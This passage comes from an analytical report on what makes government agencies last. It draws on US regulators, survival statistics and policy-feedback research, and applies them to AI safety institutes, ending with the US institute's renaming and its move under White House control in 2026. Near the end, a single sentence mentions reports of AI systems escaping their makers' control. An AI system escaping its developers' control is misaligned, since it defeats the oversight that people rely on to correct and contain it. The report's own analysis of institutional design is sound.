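The EPA's legal duties survived as well. The Clean Air Act was due for renewal in 1982, but the Reagan administration chose to make changes through budgets and appointments instead of trying to rewrite the law. When Gorsuch left, the agency still had the authority to resume the work.

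The exception was the noise pollution office. Its director closed it as ordered and found other jobs for all the staff. He believed that no statute protected the programme, although the Noise Control Act of 1972 had given the EPA the job of setting noise standards. That law is still in force, but the EPA lost the office that carried it out. A statute is apparently weak protection if nobody with influence insists that the government act on it.

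### Terry Moe and deliberate weakness

Some of these agencies' difficulties may have been intentional. The American political scientist Terry Moe argued in a 1989 essay that an agency's opponents help design it and want it to work badly. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the essay, quotes him as saying that American bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective".

In Moe's account, the groups that win the fight to create an agency know that their opponents may control the government later, so they try to limit what future politicians can do. They favour detailed mandates, deadlines, professional staff and decisions that can be defended in court. These features protect the agency but also make it rigid. The losing side usually has enough votes to demand a compromise, and it asks for procedures that let opponents appeal and delay, objective assessments of each decision's consequences,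 and appointments that politicians can control. Presidents then add their own controls. Moe thought that choices made at the founding usually last longer and matter more than later ones.

This helps to explain why carmakers could sue before a NHTSA rule took effect. Mashaw and Harfst's explanation is instead that American legal culture distrusts broad rules made in advance and is more comfortable punishing a particular failure afterwards. Both explanations can be true. The unanimous vote in 1966 does not settle the matter, because opponents who can't stop a popular bill still have good reason to try to shape its details.

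If Moe is right, developers have little reason to build weaknesses into an AI safety institute that can't compel them to do anything, but its supporters also have less reason to fight for deadlines, rights to sue and protected appointments. The institute could therefore start with a simpler and more effective structure than the EPA had, but it could also be much easier for a later government to redirect. A proposal to give it binding powers would also give its opponents a chance to redesign it.

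### Consumer products and the return of alarm

The Consumer Product Safety Commission is one of Moe's main examples. In 1970 a national inquiry estimated that household products injured 20 million Americans and killed 30,000 each year. Senator Warren Magnuson and the consumer movement pressed for a regulator. The commission opened in 1973, and manufacturers and retailers bore the costs. Its supporters made it an independent body with several commissioners. Its opponents secured a cumbersome process that required the commission to invite outsiders to draft safety standards. Moe called the result "a structural reflection of competitive politics".

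In 1981 Reagan's budget director, David Stockman, wanted to abolish the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Congress refused, but it cut the agency's budget by roughly 30% and required it to rely on industry's voluntary standards wherever these would adequately reduce a risk. The commission survived, but its staff fell from almost 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007, too few to inspect more than a tiny fraction of the products it was responsible for.

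In 2007, companies recalled millions of imported toys, many of them because of lead paint. Congress passed a law in 2008 that set strict limits on lead in children's products and required independent testing. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's budget rose from about $63 million in 2007 to about $118 million in 2010.

Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, described such a cycle when the commission was only a few years old. In his model, politicians make an agency serve an unorganised group as long as the issue affects how people vote. Once it no longer does, only producers offer political rewards, and the agency turns towards them. If the public becomes interested again, the agency can turn back. Weingast tested the model on the budgets of regulators in five fields and thought it fitted four of them, though he called the results tentative.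 The events of 2007 and 2008 are better evidence because they came thirty years after the model. They also involved poisonous toys and familiar brands, a danger voters could understand more easily than most.

The revival did not make the commission secure. In 2025 Donald Trump removed its three Democratic members, and it lost its quorum that August when one of the two remaining members resigned, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). The administration also proposed moving the commission's work into the health department. Bicycle Retailer's *CPSC proposes reorganization, budget reduction, and staff cuts* (2025) reports that the plan would cut funding by 10.5% and staff by 14%. The Consumer Federation of America, which opposed the transfer, pointed out that it would need an act of Congress.

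The commission regained its quorum in September 2026, when the second of two new members took office. Its acting chairman called its enforcement "unprecedented" in CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026), so the lack of a quorum had not stopped all its work. The founders' safeguard for the commission's independence is still in the statute, but it may no longer have any force. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided a case about the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, and the law firm Covington's *The CPSC Under Presidential Control* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss CPSC members at will too.

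### What organised labour could protect

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, was set up under a 1970 law and faced the same hostile administration in 1981. But it belongs in a different cell of Wilson's table, because unions had fought for it and were still there to defend it. According to Moe, unions added provisions to force the agency to act, and business groups got its functions split among three bodies. OSHA writes and enforces the rules, a separate institute does the research, and an independent commission hears employers' appeals.

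OSHA's staff fell by around 30% between 1980 and 2007, from almost 3,000 to about 2,100, compared with a fall of about 60% at the CPSC. OSHA's smaller fall would fit with the idea that an organised ally helps an agency, although other differences between the two could also explain it. Unions could not protect every rule. In November 2000, after years of work, OSHA issued a rule on injuries from repetitive movements and heavy lifting. Business groups campaigned against it, and Congress struck it down four months later.

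OSHA's history therefore shows that organised support can limit an agency's losses, but an agency can stay open without unions, as the EPA and the CPSC did. The EPA also had organised allies, of a kind that Olson's theory would not have predicted.

### An adviser with few enemies

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) resembles an AI safety institute in several ways that the regulators don't. Congress set it up under a 1972 law to study the effects of new technology and explain them to legislators. Its entrepreneur was Emilio Daddario, a congressman from Connecticut who had campaigned for it since the 1960s and became its first director. Legislators wanted their own source of expertise and weren't responding to any single disaster. They had been relying on the executive branch for advice when they voted on projects such as supersonic airliners.

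The office could not give orders to any company, so its costs fell on taxpayers. In its last full year it had around 200 staff and a budget of about $22 million, or about eight cents per American. Its benefits were also diffuse, except for those to the congressional committees that requested its reports. In Wilson's terms this is close to majoritarian politics, with a little client politics because of the committees.

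After its founder, Daddario, left in 1977, the office built a strong reputation for careful work under later directors. It also made some enemies, particularly among supporters of Reagan's missile defence programme, which it had criticised. But the immediate cause of its closure was the Republican victory in the 1994 elections. The new majority had promised to shrink the government and wanted to start with Congress itself. The office was an easy target because it was small and had mostly served committees under Democratic chairmen.

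Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman from New York, led an effort to save the Office of Technology Assessment, and the House voted to keep it going. But the final spending bill provided only enough money to shut the office down, and it closed in September 1995. Scientists and former staff protested, but no industry had depended on its reports and few voters had heard of it. Congress never repealed the law that created it.

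The closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) counts against Wilson's expectation that agencies persist. It also suggests that the prediction that a statute, professional staff or organised allies can replace an agency's founders needs qualifying. The OTA had a statute, excellent staff and a board of twelve legislators divided equally between the parties, but it closed because it lacked allies powerful enough to make closing it politically difficult.

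The OTA is a closer match than NHTSA for most AI safety institutes in powers, cost and public profile. Its customers are less similar. The OTA served a legislature that could get advice elsewhere, whereas an institute that tests whether models can help with cyber attacks or chemical weapons may serve security agencies, which are harder to replace and politically stronger than a committee chairman. Developers may also value an institute's tests, while no company gained anything similar from an OTA report. Support from security agencies and developers could protect an institute from closure, but it might also change what the institute does.

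NHTSA may be the better guide to an institute's daily work, because it also tests products and negotiates with the companies that make them. But NHTSA could order changes, while an institute has to rely on developers' cooperation. If developers stopped supplying models, an institute could keep its staff and budget but have much less to test. The OTA never faced this danger, because it could write a report without any company's permission.

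The Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, later took up part of the OTA's work. It began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. But after the OTA closed, Congress went years without a dedicated source of this advice. For an institute that monitors a fast-moving technology, a gap that long could matter as much as permanent closure.

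### The cases side by side

| | NHTSA | EPA | CPSC | OSHA | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding event** | Corvair defects and the spying on Nader | Concern about pollution; Earth Day | Inquiry into household injuries | Union campaign over workplace injuries | Congress's need for its own advice |
| **Main entrepreneurs** | Nader | Muskie, Jackson | Magnuson, consumer groups | Unions | Daddario |
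| **Who bore the costs** | Carmakers | Industry, cities | Manufacturers, retailers | Employers | Taxpayers |
| **After the founders** | Fewer rules, more recalls, then cooperation | Attack in 1981–83, then recovery | Near-abolition in 1981; revival in 2008 | Cuts and blocked rules | High reputation, then closure |
| **Money or staff** | Budget down from $259m to $211m, 1979 to the late 1980s | Budget down from $1.35bn to $1.04bn, 1981–83 | Staff down from almost 1,000 to about 400, 1980–2007 | Staff down from almost 3,000 to about 2,100, 1980–2007 | About $22m a year before closure |
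| **Organisation** | Survived | Survived | Survived | Survived | Closed in 1995 |
| **Purpose** | Partly survived, by gentler methods | Largely recovered | Faded, then revived | Partly survived | Lapsed, then partly returned elsewhere |

These cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how likely each outcome is. The EPA is famous because an attack on it failed, and people still write about the OTA because Congress closed it. An agency that quietly did its job for forty years or disappeared after three is less likely to appear in such a list. Survival rates across all agencies give a better estimate of the odds.

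The regulators are also less independent as cases than they look. All of them began within seven years, when consumer and environmental campaigners were strong, and all faced the Reagan administration in 1981. They may have survived because of a feature they share, or because of something about Congress at the time, such as the Democratic majority in the House throughout Reagan's presidency. Democrats no longer had that majority when the OTA lost its funding in 1995.

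All five agencies are American, which matters particularly when comparing them with the British institute. A British government usually controls the House of Commons, so it can create or close a public body without the obstacles that protected the EPA and the CPSC.

Hindsight also makes these outcomes look more predictable than they were. Gorsuch might have stayed in office for years if Kaufman had kept quiet. If the final spending bill had kept the OTA, as the House had voted to do, people might now cite it as an example of how expertise and a bipartisan board protect an agency that has no power.

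## What later research says about which agencies last

Herbert Kaufman, an American political scientist, was one of the first to count how many agencies die. For *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), he listed 175 organisations that existed inside American executive departments in 1923 and checked which were still there in 1973. Only 27 had disappeared, or about 15%, an average of roughly one agency in 300 each year.

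David Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, got a very different result. He followed 426 agencies that the American government created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had closed by 1997. Lewis reported this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%.

### Why the two counts disagree

Most of the difference comes from the samples. Suppose a government opened twenty agencies in 1935 and closed fifteen of them by 1950. Kaufman, who looked only at 1923 and 1973, would have recorded five new agencies and no closures. His 1923 list had a similar bias because it omitted agencies that had already failed. He also left out independent agencies, which may be easier to close than those inside a department. Lewis tracked each agency from its creation, so his figures included those that closed early.

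Lewis's 59% measures how often organisations end, and is a much weaker measure of how often governments abandon a task. He counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and function all changed. A new name alone didn't count, and neither did moving an agency whole to another department. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it closed four older narcotics agencies, so Lewis recorded four terminations even though the government was expanding the work. In almost every case, another agency took over at least some of the functions.

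Lewis also excluded advisory commissions, research institutions, and offices too small to appear in the official government manual. An AI safety institute could fall under any of these exclusions. The data do include at least one somewhat similar agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, but the sample's averages are only a starting point for judging the institutes.

### From a yearly risk to a ten-year chance

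Researchers who study agency survival usually use a hazard rate, the chance that an agency closes in a given year if it has lasted until then. If 4 of 100 new agencies close in their first year, the hazard rate that year is 4%. If 6 more close in the second year, the hazard rate is 6 out of the remaining 96, or 6.25%.

Lewis's main analysis covers 251 terminations in 6,477 agency-years, where one agency open for one year counts as one agency-year. Dividing the first number by the second gives an average hazard of about 3.9%. An agency with that risk has a 96.1% chance of getting through each year, so its chance of getting through ten is 0.961 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 67%. (Subtracting 3.9 points ten times would give 61%, which is too low because each year's risk applies only to the agencies still open.)

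Lewis estimated that the hazard rose by about 67% under an unfriendly president, meaning one from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. Unfriendly presidents were in office for about 46% of the agency-years. If the average hazard is 3.9% a year and everything else is equal, the hazard must be about 3% under a friendly president and 5% under an unfriendly one. By the same method as before, an agency has a 74% chance of surviving ten friendly years, a 60% chance of surviving ten unfriendly years, and a 65% chance of surviving four friendly years followed by six unfriendly ones.

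So even an agency whose founding party loses power early is more likely than not to be open after ten years, though its odds are much worse than those Kaufman found.

### Is the first year the most dangerous?

Treating an agency's risk of termination as constant is a simplification, and political scientists have disagreed about how the risk changes with age. Anthony Downs, who described the issue-attention cycle, thought that an agency was most vulnerable at birth and became safer as it gained supporters. Theories of agency design, such as Terry Moe's, seem to imply that the risk rises with age, because the coalition that protects an agency is strongest just after creating it.

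Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises to a peak and then falls. In their model, politicians don't know at first whether a new agency is competent or will follow their wishes. They learn mainly from failures and acts of defiance, which are rare. Closing an agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so politicians wait until the expected benefit exceeds the cost by enough to outweigh the value of waiting for more information. If closing an agency would cost $5 million and seems likely to save $6 million, for example, a politician may still wait a year in case the agency turns out to be good. The risk is lower for old agencies because by then politicians have usually closed the ones that failed badly.

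They tested this on 398 of the agencies in Lewis's data, excluding those meant to be temporary. The hazard did rise and then fall, even after they accounted for changes in party control. The timing of the peak is less certain. It comes at about five years in their simplest graph and between five and twelve in their statistical models, and they favor twelve in their conclusion. In the model that makes the fewest assumptions about the shape of the curve, the hazard is the same in the second and fifth years, and the difference between the first and fifth years is barely significant even at the lenient 10% level. The evidence that older agencies are safer is stronger than the evidence that brand new ones are.

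Government programmes are similarly vulnerable in their early years. A programme is a line of activity, such as a grant scheme, and one agency may run dozens. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. The political scientist Eric Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that, in their results, a programme had a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing substantially in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between 60% and 66% of programmes last ten years without doing either. This measure is closer to survival of purpose than Lewis's is, because it counts substantial changes as well as closures.

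The British and American institutes will both turn five in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election. If an agency's risk of being abolished peaks at five years, the institutes are close to their most dangerous period. If it peaks at twelve, most of the risk is still ahead of them, and three years of survival is weak evidence that an institute is secure.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were safer when the government had a large deficit, although politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, for example for severance pay, moving its duties elsewhere and buying off its defenders. The finding is somewhat fragile, since the effect shrank and sometimes lost statistical significance when they accounted for the number of new agencies created each year. Closing an institute with a budget of $10 million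 would barely change the deficit, so a government that says it is closing one to save money probably has another reason.

### When the other party takes over

Lewis explains the party effect this way: opponents who lost the fight over an agency's creation try again to get rid of it when they gain power. They have the best chance when one party controls both the presidency and Congress, because the agency then has no protector in either. Lewis found that the hazard of termination was about twice as high under unified government as under divided government.

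Lewis reports that a complete switch, from unified control by one party to unified control by the other, raised the hazard by 236%. He seems to have added the separate percentage effects, but effects in this kind of model multiply. Multiplying his published estimates gives a hazard nearly five times as high as under a divided government with no change of party. Both figures describe an unusual situation and rest on fewer cases than the average does.

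One of his examples, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, closely resembles an AI safety institute. It did research for the Department of Agriculture. Its forecasts of cotton prices angered members of Congress, and southern conservatives objected to how its survey of a Mississippi community dealt with race. The Farm Bureau Federation, a powerful farmers' group, had always opposed it. When Dwight Eisenhower became president, his agriculture secretary closed the bureau and divided its functions between two other agencies, which could continue the research.

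After Republicans won Congress in 1994, the new majority wanted to abolish three science agencies in the Interior Department. It eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as a separate body, but most of the staff and work moved to the third agency, the Geological Survey, which had existed since 1879 and survived. Age alone can't explain the different outcomes, because the Bureau of Mines was more than eighty years old.

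Berry, Burden and Howell found the same pattern for programmes, which Congress cut, altered and eliminated more often after party control of Congress changed. Programme eliminations rose sharply in Ronald Reagan's first year as president.

British evidence is mixed. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied executive agencies, which are semi-separate units that carry out a ministry's work, from 1989 to 2012. They found that ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. This can happen without an election, since a prime minister can replace a minister at any time. But O'Leary (2015) found no significant effect of political turnover on which public bodies the new coalition government planned to abolish or merge in 2010. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be on the list. Both results can be right,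 because a government reorganizing hundreds of bodies at once may care more about their type than their origins, while a minister trying to build a reputation will notice who created each agency.

James and colleagues also found that agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close. This is hard to reconcile with Carpenter and Lewis's model, in which politicians learn from failure. But missing a target is a much smaller event than a scandal, and Carpenter and Lewis never tested whether closures followed particular failures. They inferred the learning from how the risk of closure changes with an agency's age. An institute can't assume that good work will protect it.

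### How much does the law protect an agency?

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) examines whether legal protections keep an agency open. They might because laws are hard to repeal, but Lewis thought this explanation was incomplete, since a new majority can pass a new law. He added that Congress has less desire to close agencies that the president can't easily control. A president can push an ordinary agency towards policies that most legislators dislike, while an agency with protected leaders stays closer to what the middle of Congress wants. Lewis assumed this difference in policy, because nobody has a measure of policy that works across hundreds of agencies.

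Agencies that Congress had created by statute had a chance of surviving fifteen years that was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than those created by executive action. The gap was 20 to 30 points at fifty years. Other protections had effects too:

| Feature | Chance of surviving fifty years with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory functions | About 48% | About 25% |
| Freedom from the White House's normal budget review | Nearly 60% | About 20% |
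| Leaders with fixed terms | About 35% | About 25% |

Executive action takes several forms, and the differences matter for institutes that a minister or department set up. The estimates in Carpenter and Lewis imply that an agency created by a department head had about two-thirds of the yearly risk of termination faced by one created by a president's executive order, while an agency created by statute had about a third of that risk.

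These comparisons don't prove that a statute itself protects an agency. Congress may write careful statutes for agencies that already have powerful supporters, and those supporters may be what keeps the agencies open. Lewis accounted for each agency's function and the political conditions at its creation, but had no measure of how strongly outside groups supported it. Agencies with good odds can also close, as the Office of Technology Assessment did despite having both a statute and freedom from White House budget review.

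A protection's value may also change as an agency ages. In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and van Steenbergen studied agencies that began during Franklin Roosevelt's first term. They confirmed that design affected survival, but found that its effects varied over an agency's life.

Legal protection is likely to be weaker in Britain. Lewis cites Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell's argument that parties in two-party parliamentary systems instead protect a policy by delivering benefits early, spreading them widely and helping the beneficiaries to organise. Reversing the policy then becomes politically painful, even though it is legally easy.

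### Why some reforms last

Political scientists call this process policy feedback. *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* (Haselswerdt 2014) describes it as programmes changing the political arena in which later decisions take place. Paul Pierson, who did much to develop the idea in the 1990s, argued that a policy gives people resources and reasons to organise, and affects how they understand their interests. A pension scheme, for instance, gives pensioners an income to defend and a reason to see themselves as a group.

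Pierson's comparison of Reagan and Margaret Thatcher shows why newer programs are easier to cut. Reagan proposed cutting early-retirement benefits in 1981, but the plan collapsed almost at once under strong opposition. Thatcher's government had more success against a state pension linked to earnings, which had begun only in 1978. Few people had built up much entitlement to it, so few had much to lose. The government gave up on abolishing the scheme but cut it heavily in 1986 and encouraged workers to leave it for private pensions, which gave those who switched an interest in keeping the replacement.

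Pensions are an easy case because the benefits are large and personal. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik asked what happens to general-interest reforms, which take privileges from organised groups for the benefit of a broad public. Their politics are entrepreneurial in Wilson's sense, so the beneficiaries are unlikely to defend them. Patashnik concluded that such a reform lasts if it breaks up the old coalition and leads powerful groups to invest in ways that depend on the new arrangement.

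Airline deregulation did both. Congress passed it in 1978, and the Civil Aeronautics Board closed at the end of 1984. The established airlines had once defended the board together, but competition set them against each other and brought in new carriers. Airlines spent heavily on aircraft and hub networks, investments that made sense only if they could choose their own routes and fares. Bringing back the old system would have made much of this investment worthless. Passengers liked lower fares, but the reform didn't depend on passengers organising to defend them.

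The tax reform of 1986, which traded loopholes for lower rates, was less successful. It left the same lobbyists dealing with the same congressional committees, and few firms made investments that depended on a simple tax code. Congress raised the top rate from 28% to 31% in 1990 and to 39.6% in 1993, and gradually added new tax breaks. Congress reversed its 1996 farm reform more fully. That law was meant to end subsidies that rose when crop prices fell and instead give farmers fixed payments that would shrink over time. The farm lobby remained intact, and farmers had made few changes that would have left them worse off if the old system returned. When prices dropped in the late 1990s, Congress voted emergency aid, and in 2002 it restored payments linked to prices.

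An AI safety institute is a reform of this kind only if it restrains somebody, but Patashnik's question still applies to it: who would have wasted money if the institute closed tomorrow? A developer that gives the government a model for a few weeks has invested almost nothing. An insurer that sets its premiums by the institute's results, a testing company that has built its products around the institute's methods, or a developer that has spent years adapting its release process to government tests would lose much more. A founder who wants the institute to last should therefore encourage others to build things that depend on it.

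The same process can work against a policy. Patashnik's later book, *Countermobilization* (2023), is about policies that provoke a backlash. A policy that visibly threatens an organised group gives that group a reason to recruit allies and raise money. Giving an institute binding powers could have that effect on developers.

Even generous benefits don't guarantee that a program will last. Scheffler (2024) examined parts of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, that Congress or the courts later repealed or cut back, sometimes before they took effect. Scheffler partly blames "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law pass make it easier to undo. A voluntary institute involves a similar trade-off. Its lack of powers makes it easy to set up but also leaves few people with a stake in keeping it.

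*Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* (2012) compares the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment, all of which Congress closed, with the National Endowment for the Arts, which survived the same kind of attack. It attributes the arts agency's survival to a lively network of supporters. This fits Patashnik's argument, but four cases are too few to separate the network's effect from the other differences between the agencies. The network also did not stop Congress from cutting the arts agency's budget by almost 40% in 1996.

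### Harvey Wiley's laboratory

Officials can recruit supporters for their agency rather than wait for them to appear. Daniel Carpenter, Lewis's co-author, made this argument in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), a history of American agencies between the Civil War and the 1920s. He argued that an agency gains real independence when its officials develop abilities that nobody else has and become known for them among groups that have little else in common. Politicians then find it politically damaging to overrule the agency, and no single group is important enough to control it.

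Harvey Wiley became chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture in 1883. For more than twenty years his laboratory had roughly the powers of a modern AI safety institute. It could analyse food and publish what it found, but couldn't stop the sale of any product. From 1887 it issued reports on adulteration in products from butter to wine.

In 1902 Wiley began feeding common preservatives, including borax, to twelve young men who had volunteered, to see if they became ill. Newspapers named them the Poison Squad and followed their meals closely. The trials were crude science but superb publicity, because they gave newspapers a human story about an obscure chemical question.

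Wiley also spent years building a coalition of women's clubs, state food chemists, doctors, and manufacturers whose purer products faced cheap competition. In Wilson's terms, some of these firms had a concentrated interest in a law that would mainly benefit the public. In 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* alarmed the public with its descriptions of filthy meatpacking plants. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act that June and assigned Wiley's bureau to examine products for violations.

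Wiley soon lost much of his influence. He wanted to forbid additives such as saccharin, which President Theodore Roosevelt took himself, and Roosevelt appointed a board of outside scientists to review his judgements. Wiley resigned in 1912, but the law, the laboratory and many of his allies remained. In 1927 the government moved the bureau's regulatory work into a separate body, which became the Food and Drug Administration in 1930. After a toxic medicine killed more than a hundred people in 1937, Congress gave the agency the power to keep new drugs off the market until companies showed it that they were safe.

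Under Lewis's rules, the 1927 reorganisation might have counted as a termination, although it helped Wiley's purpose survive. Closure statistics can fail to distinguish an agency that a government breaks up from one that outgrows its original form.

Wiley had advantages that the founders of an AI safety institute lack. He stayed for 29 years, under presidents of both parties, whereas the founders may have only a year or two before an election. Everyone ate the products he tested. Above all, he could publish, and a laboratory that reports only to companies or security agencies would struggle to build a reputation with anyone else. His case is also as hand-picked as those of the five later agencies, since historians seldom write about government scientists who tried similar methods and failed.

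### A checklist for an institute

The research suggests seven things to check when judging whether an institute is likely to last. Four are supported mainly by statistics, two by case studies, and one, a separate budget line, has little support from either.

| What to check | What helps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute that creates the institute and gives it duties | Statistical: Lewis found about half the yearly risk for agencies created by statute, but only in the United States |
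| Place in government | Regulatory functions, and leaders whom the executive can't easily replace | Statistical: Lewis on American agencies; O'Leary on the weakness of British advisory bodies |
| Budget line | A separate line makes cuts easier for outsiders to see | Statistical, but Lewis found no reliable effect on survival |
| Organised beneficiaries | Groups that have invested in the institute's work and would lose by its closure | Case studies: Patashnik, Pierson, and the comparison of four agencies facing abolition |
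| Reputation | Respect from several groups that don't depend on each other | Case studies: Carpenter's history; James and colleagues found that meeting official targets is not enough |
| Age | More than ten or twelve years | Statistical: Carpenter and Lewis, who are unsure when the risk peaks |
| Distance from the founding party | The founders' party, or better still the same minister, still in office | Statistical: strong for American agencies, mixed for British ones |

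Nobody has measured organised support and reputation across hundreds of agencies. Carpenter and Lewis explain that this would require more than 6,500 observations, one for each agency's relations with interest groups in each year of its life. The lack of statistics is therefore no reason to give these two factors less weight. They are also a better guide to whether an agency keeps its purpose, because a statute can keep an office open while its staff do something else, but groups that rely on particular tests will notice if the tests stop.

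The items aren't independent, so adding them up into a score would be a mistake. An institute with strong allies is more likely to get a statute, and an older institute has had more time to gain allies and to outlast its founding party's time in office. The items also change at different speeds. An election can change the governing party's distance from the founding party overnight, while a reputation may take a decade to build, so a young institute may have to survive its first hostile government without one.

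## The American institute tested against the predictions

The American institute has outlasted the administration that founded it, but it has had several heads, and its budget is about the same as at the start. Wilson's theory is less helpful in explaining the main event of 2026, when the White House began to manage the institute directly while leaving it without a permanent director.

### The founders and the first budget

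Alarm about AI grew in 2023 without a disaster to prompt it. ChatGPT had gained a mass audience within weeks of its launch in November 2022. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 30 October, Joe Biden signed an executive order that gave the Commerce Department a long list of tasks on AI, including writing guidelines for testing models. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute in London two days later, as Rishi Sunak's summit on AI safety opened. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's laboratory for measurement and standards.

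Biden, Harris and Raimondo had an easier task than most of Wilson's policy entrepreneurs, because the companies cooperated. According to ABC News, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the new body and to follow the government's guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

The institute's founders never obtained a statute establishing it. Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2024 but left the institute's existence to the Commerce Department. So when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, the institute could continue for as long as the new commerce secretary allowed. The secretary could also rename it, change its work or share control of it without asking Congress. Howard Lutnick, who took over the department in February 2025, has since done at least two of these.

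### Three names and an empty post

The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had advised Biden on economic policy. She took the job in February 2024 and left a year later, within weeks of Trump's inauguration. Any agency might lose a political appointee after a change of president, so her departure alone is weak evidence about the institute.

In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. According to MeriTalk, officials said that dropping the word "safety" reflected a new focus on innovation and standards. Much of the institute's work continued, however. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman from California who later wrote the main bills on the institute, said it had kept "many of the same functions" under both governments. Later in 2025 it published a comparison of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with leading American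 ones, and considered what DeepSeek's models might mean for national security.

The institute took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026. The name is weak evidence of a new purpose, because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence. NIST has relabelled its general web page on AI in the same way, but the page, *Super intelligence* (2017), still describes research, testing, guidelines and standards, and still links to the older "AI Risk Management Framework".

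The turnover of directors is harder to dismiss. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and was advising the deputy commerce secretary before he joined the institute. Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

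Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. He had already spent some weeks looking at candidates for the permanent job, and Commerce officials expected to name someone in the coming weeks. In November, more than three months later, Raman was still doing both jobs.

An interim appointment would explain why Fall left so soon, but it makes the administration's record of filling the post look worse. The administration had by then gone through one permanent director within days, filled the gap with someone it didn't expect to stay, and failed to find a successor on its own timetable. AI was a prominent political issue that year, so a lack of interest in the subject can't fully explain these problems.

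### Reporting to the White House

A better explanation may be that real control of the institute had moved elsewhere. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news website The Information that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier, around April. Whoever became director that spring would have had to share the job with two officials closer to the president.

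The Associated Press reported a similar arrangement in November. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the White House had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, so outsiders don't know exactly who now approves its work.

Critics see a loss of independence and worry that political appointees could influence judgements about cyber attacks or biological weapons, or soften the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, told the Associated Press that people hope for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such posts. Critics can also point out that the institute suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems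 performed, and that by August members of Congress were asking why.

Others think that being closer to Trump could make the institute more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. This argument is reasonable, because an evaluation sent to someone who can call a developer's chief executive may do more good than a careful report that is only posted on NIST's website.

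Both readings could easily be right, because the same staff might have more say in what the government does about a dangerous model and less freedom to tell anyone else about it. If so, the institute would resemble a president's private adviser more than a public laboratory. Harvey Wiley's food chemists built up support by being useful to several groups at once. An office that serves only the White House depends on the interest of whoever is president, which could change with the next inauguration in January 2029.

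Evidence of the institute's influence or independence would help to distinguish the readings. It would show influence if its tests led the administration to delay or change the release of an American model, and independence if an unwelcome finding about an American developer reached Congress or the public. The halt in publication makes both harder to observe.

The institute still does some public work, such as the partnership through which Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark in October. A benchmark provides a method for testing models without identifying any of them as dangerous. This pattern fits Wilson's account of officials who fear blame, which predicts that an exposed agency will keep helping with methods but withhold its judgments of particular models.

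### The voluntary pact and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has also begun making new arrangements around the institute. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of November, his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

The pact, called the Accord on Super Intelligence, involves six frontier developers. The White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to put it into practice, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Trump announced the Force on 4 October, days after meeting the heads of the country's largest AI companies, according to *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (CBS News, 2026). Four officials lead it, including Jay Clayton, the director of national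 intelligence, whom Trump also made responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. Raman is not one of them. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Force has no statutory authority.

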